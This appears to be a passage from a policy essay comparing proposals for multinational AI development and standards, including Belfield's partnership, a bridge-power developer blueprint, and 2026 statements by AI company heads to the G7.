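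Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, an American-led project with three tiers of allied partners. Countries in the higher tiers paid more, and got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, one of the partners, for buying a Russian air defence system, and did not deliver the aircraft for which Turkey says it had paid $1.4 billion. The United States had a serious security reason, as France did with Iran. But allies who joined Belfield's partnership would be in the same position as Turkey, because the host would run the plant and decide who received its output.

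Sceptics doubt that a government partnership could reach the frontier. Belfield concedes that the F-35 fighter jet programme is notorious for delays and overspending, and that companies would have ordered the newest chips before governments finished planning. He proposes that the partnership commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, and hire the leading developers instead of competing with them.

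That would give the partnership the right skills, but it might still be too slow. If capability on METR's measure doubled every four months, rivals' models would improve about 23-fold in the 18 months between one of the partnership's data centres and the next. Belfield suggests that manufacturers could eventually sell the best chips only to the partnership. It would then lead because others could not compete. Either the companies would have to accept that or Congress would have to impose it, which helps explain why Belfield ranked the partnership last on feasibility.

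### A developer for middle-sized powers

Other countries could also set up a developer without the United States. Belfield treats this as a second-best option that might give the allies some leverage. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes it the main proposal. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. They argue that a country without its own frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their suppliers can restrict, or do without them and fall behind.

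Their members would be "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing but too little of each to keep up alone. The blueprint does not list them, but it mentions EU members most often, and its authors work in countries including Canada, Britain, South Korea and India. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff and receive access to the models in proportion, much as countries fund the physics laboratory CERN. Member governments would oversee appointed managers, who could act without waiting for a consensus. The blueprint leaves the voting rule to the founders.

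The obvious reason to doubt that the United States would join and stay is that it has far more AI computing power than any other country. By one estimate, it has about 75 percent of the world's total, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined.

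| Projected cost ($ billions) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading data centre's computing equipment | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

By these projections, the EU's existing commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for about one leading data centre in 2028. The estimates may be low, since Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. Developers also go through many experiments and failed attempts for every model they release.

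Abecassis and colleagues reply that members would not have to match American spending. France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek came close to the frontier with less money, and the members could concentrate on reliable models for industries that will not trust the existing ones. The members would also try to recruit researchers from abroad. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because it includes researchers born in, say, India who have spent their careers in California.

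China's experience suggests a more sober forecast. It had about three times as much computing as the G7 countries other than the United States, yet Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If METR's measure doubles every four months, that lead is more than a threefold gap. Bridge powers would probably start further behind, and the blueprint's comparison shows that they could import a model several months behind the frontier.

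The project would still have some value as insurance. If Washington cut off access again, members would have a weaker model of their own and people who could improve it. They can afford this, since $20 billion is about 0.1 percent of the combined output of MacAskill's eight allies. But according to a note in the paper, the computing would in practice come from American-designed chips, so the US government could stop the project by refusing export licences. The Netherlands and South Korea could retaliate, but that would do great harm to both sides.

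Even a successful bridge-power developer would give its members no say over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose mistakes could still harm those members. It would also add a competitor to the race. The members would have a commitment problem among themselves, because the blueprint concentrates the work in a few core facilities, fewer than there are members. A host such as France or Germany could refuse to deliver to the others.

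### Where governments and companies stood in 2026

The heads of the leading companies asked governments for international cooperation in 2026, but not for shared ownership. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they called for an American-led coalition at a closed lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, in June. According to a source there, Amodei wanted the coalition to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards.

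Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate with other democracies, and that Altman told the governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". In July Altman suggested a forum that would analyse risks, set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He said it could serve as a "governance mechanism over the labs".

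The table compares these ideas with the two forms of joint development.

| | What other governments would get | Their votes over developers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A part in writing standards | None |
| Altman's forum | Standards, analysis and access to models | None |
| Belfield's partnership | Access and benefits in return for funding | None, only consultation |
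| MacAskill's project | Equity, profits and access | 15 percent of equity for the eight allies, and a say in major decisions |

A company has good reasons to support common standards but oppose shared ownership. Common standards would spare it from following different rules in each country, and Amodei urged the G7 to "resist the temptation to splinter". Shared ownership would take control away from its founders. A company's support for an international standards body is therefore no evidence that it or its government would accept foreign directors.

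Standards could still constrain companies if governments enforced them. Brookings' writers point to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to set rules against money laundering. Countries that ignore the rules risk being blacklisted, which hurts them in financial markets. Enforcement would be harder for AI, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. It would also need the backing of Washington, which has so far avoided binding limits. The White House accord of September 2026 was voluntary, and Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He would probably be even more reluctant to accept a treaty that let foreigners vote on a training run.

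*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between them (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

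Such a channel is useful, as the 83-day delay between the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal and OpenAI's notice shows. It also avoids the commitment problem, because neither government hands over anything the other could keep. But for the same reason, it gives neither government power over the other's developers.

Altman's forum would rely on a larger promise, because a government that followed its rules would expect access to American models in return. In June, the Commerce Department cut off that kind of access with a single order.
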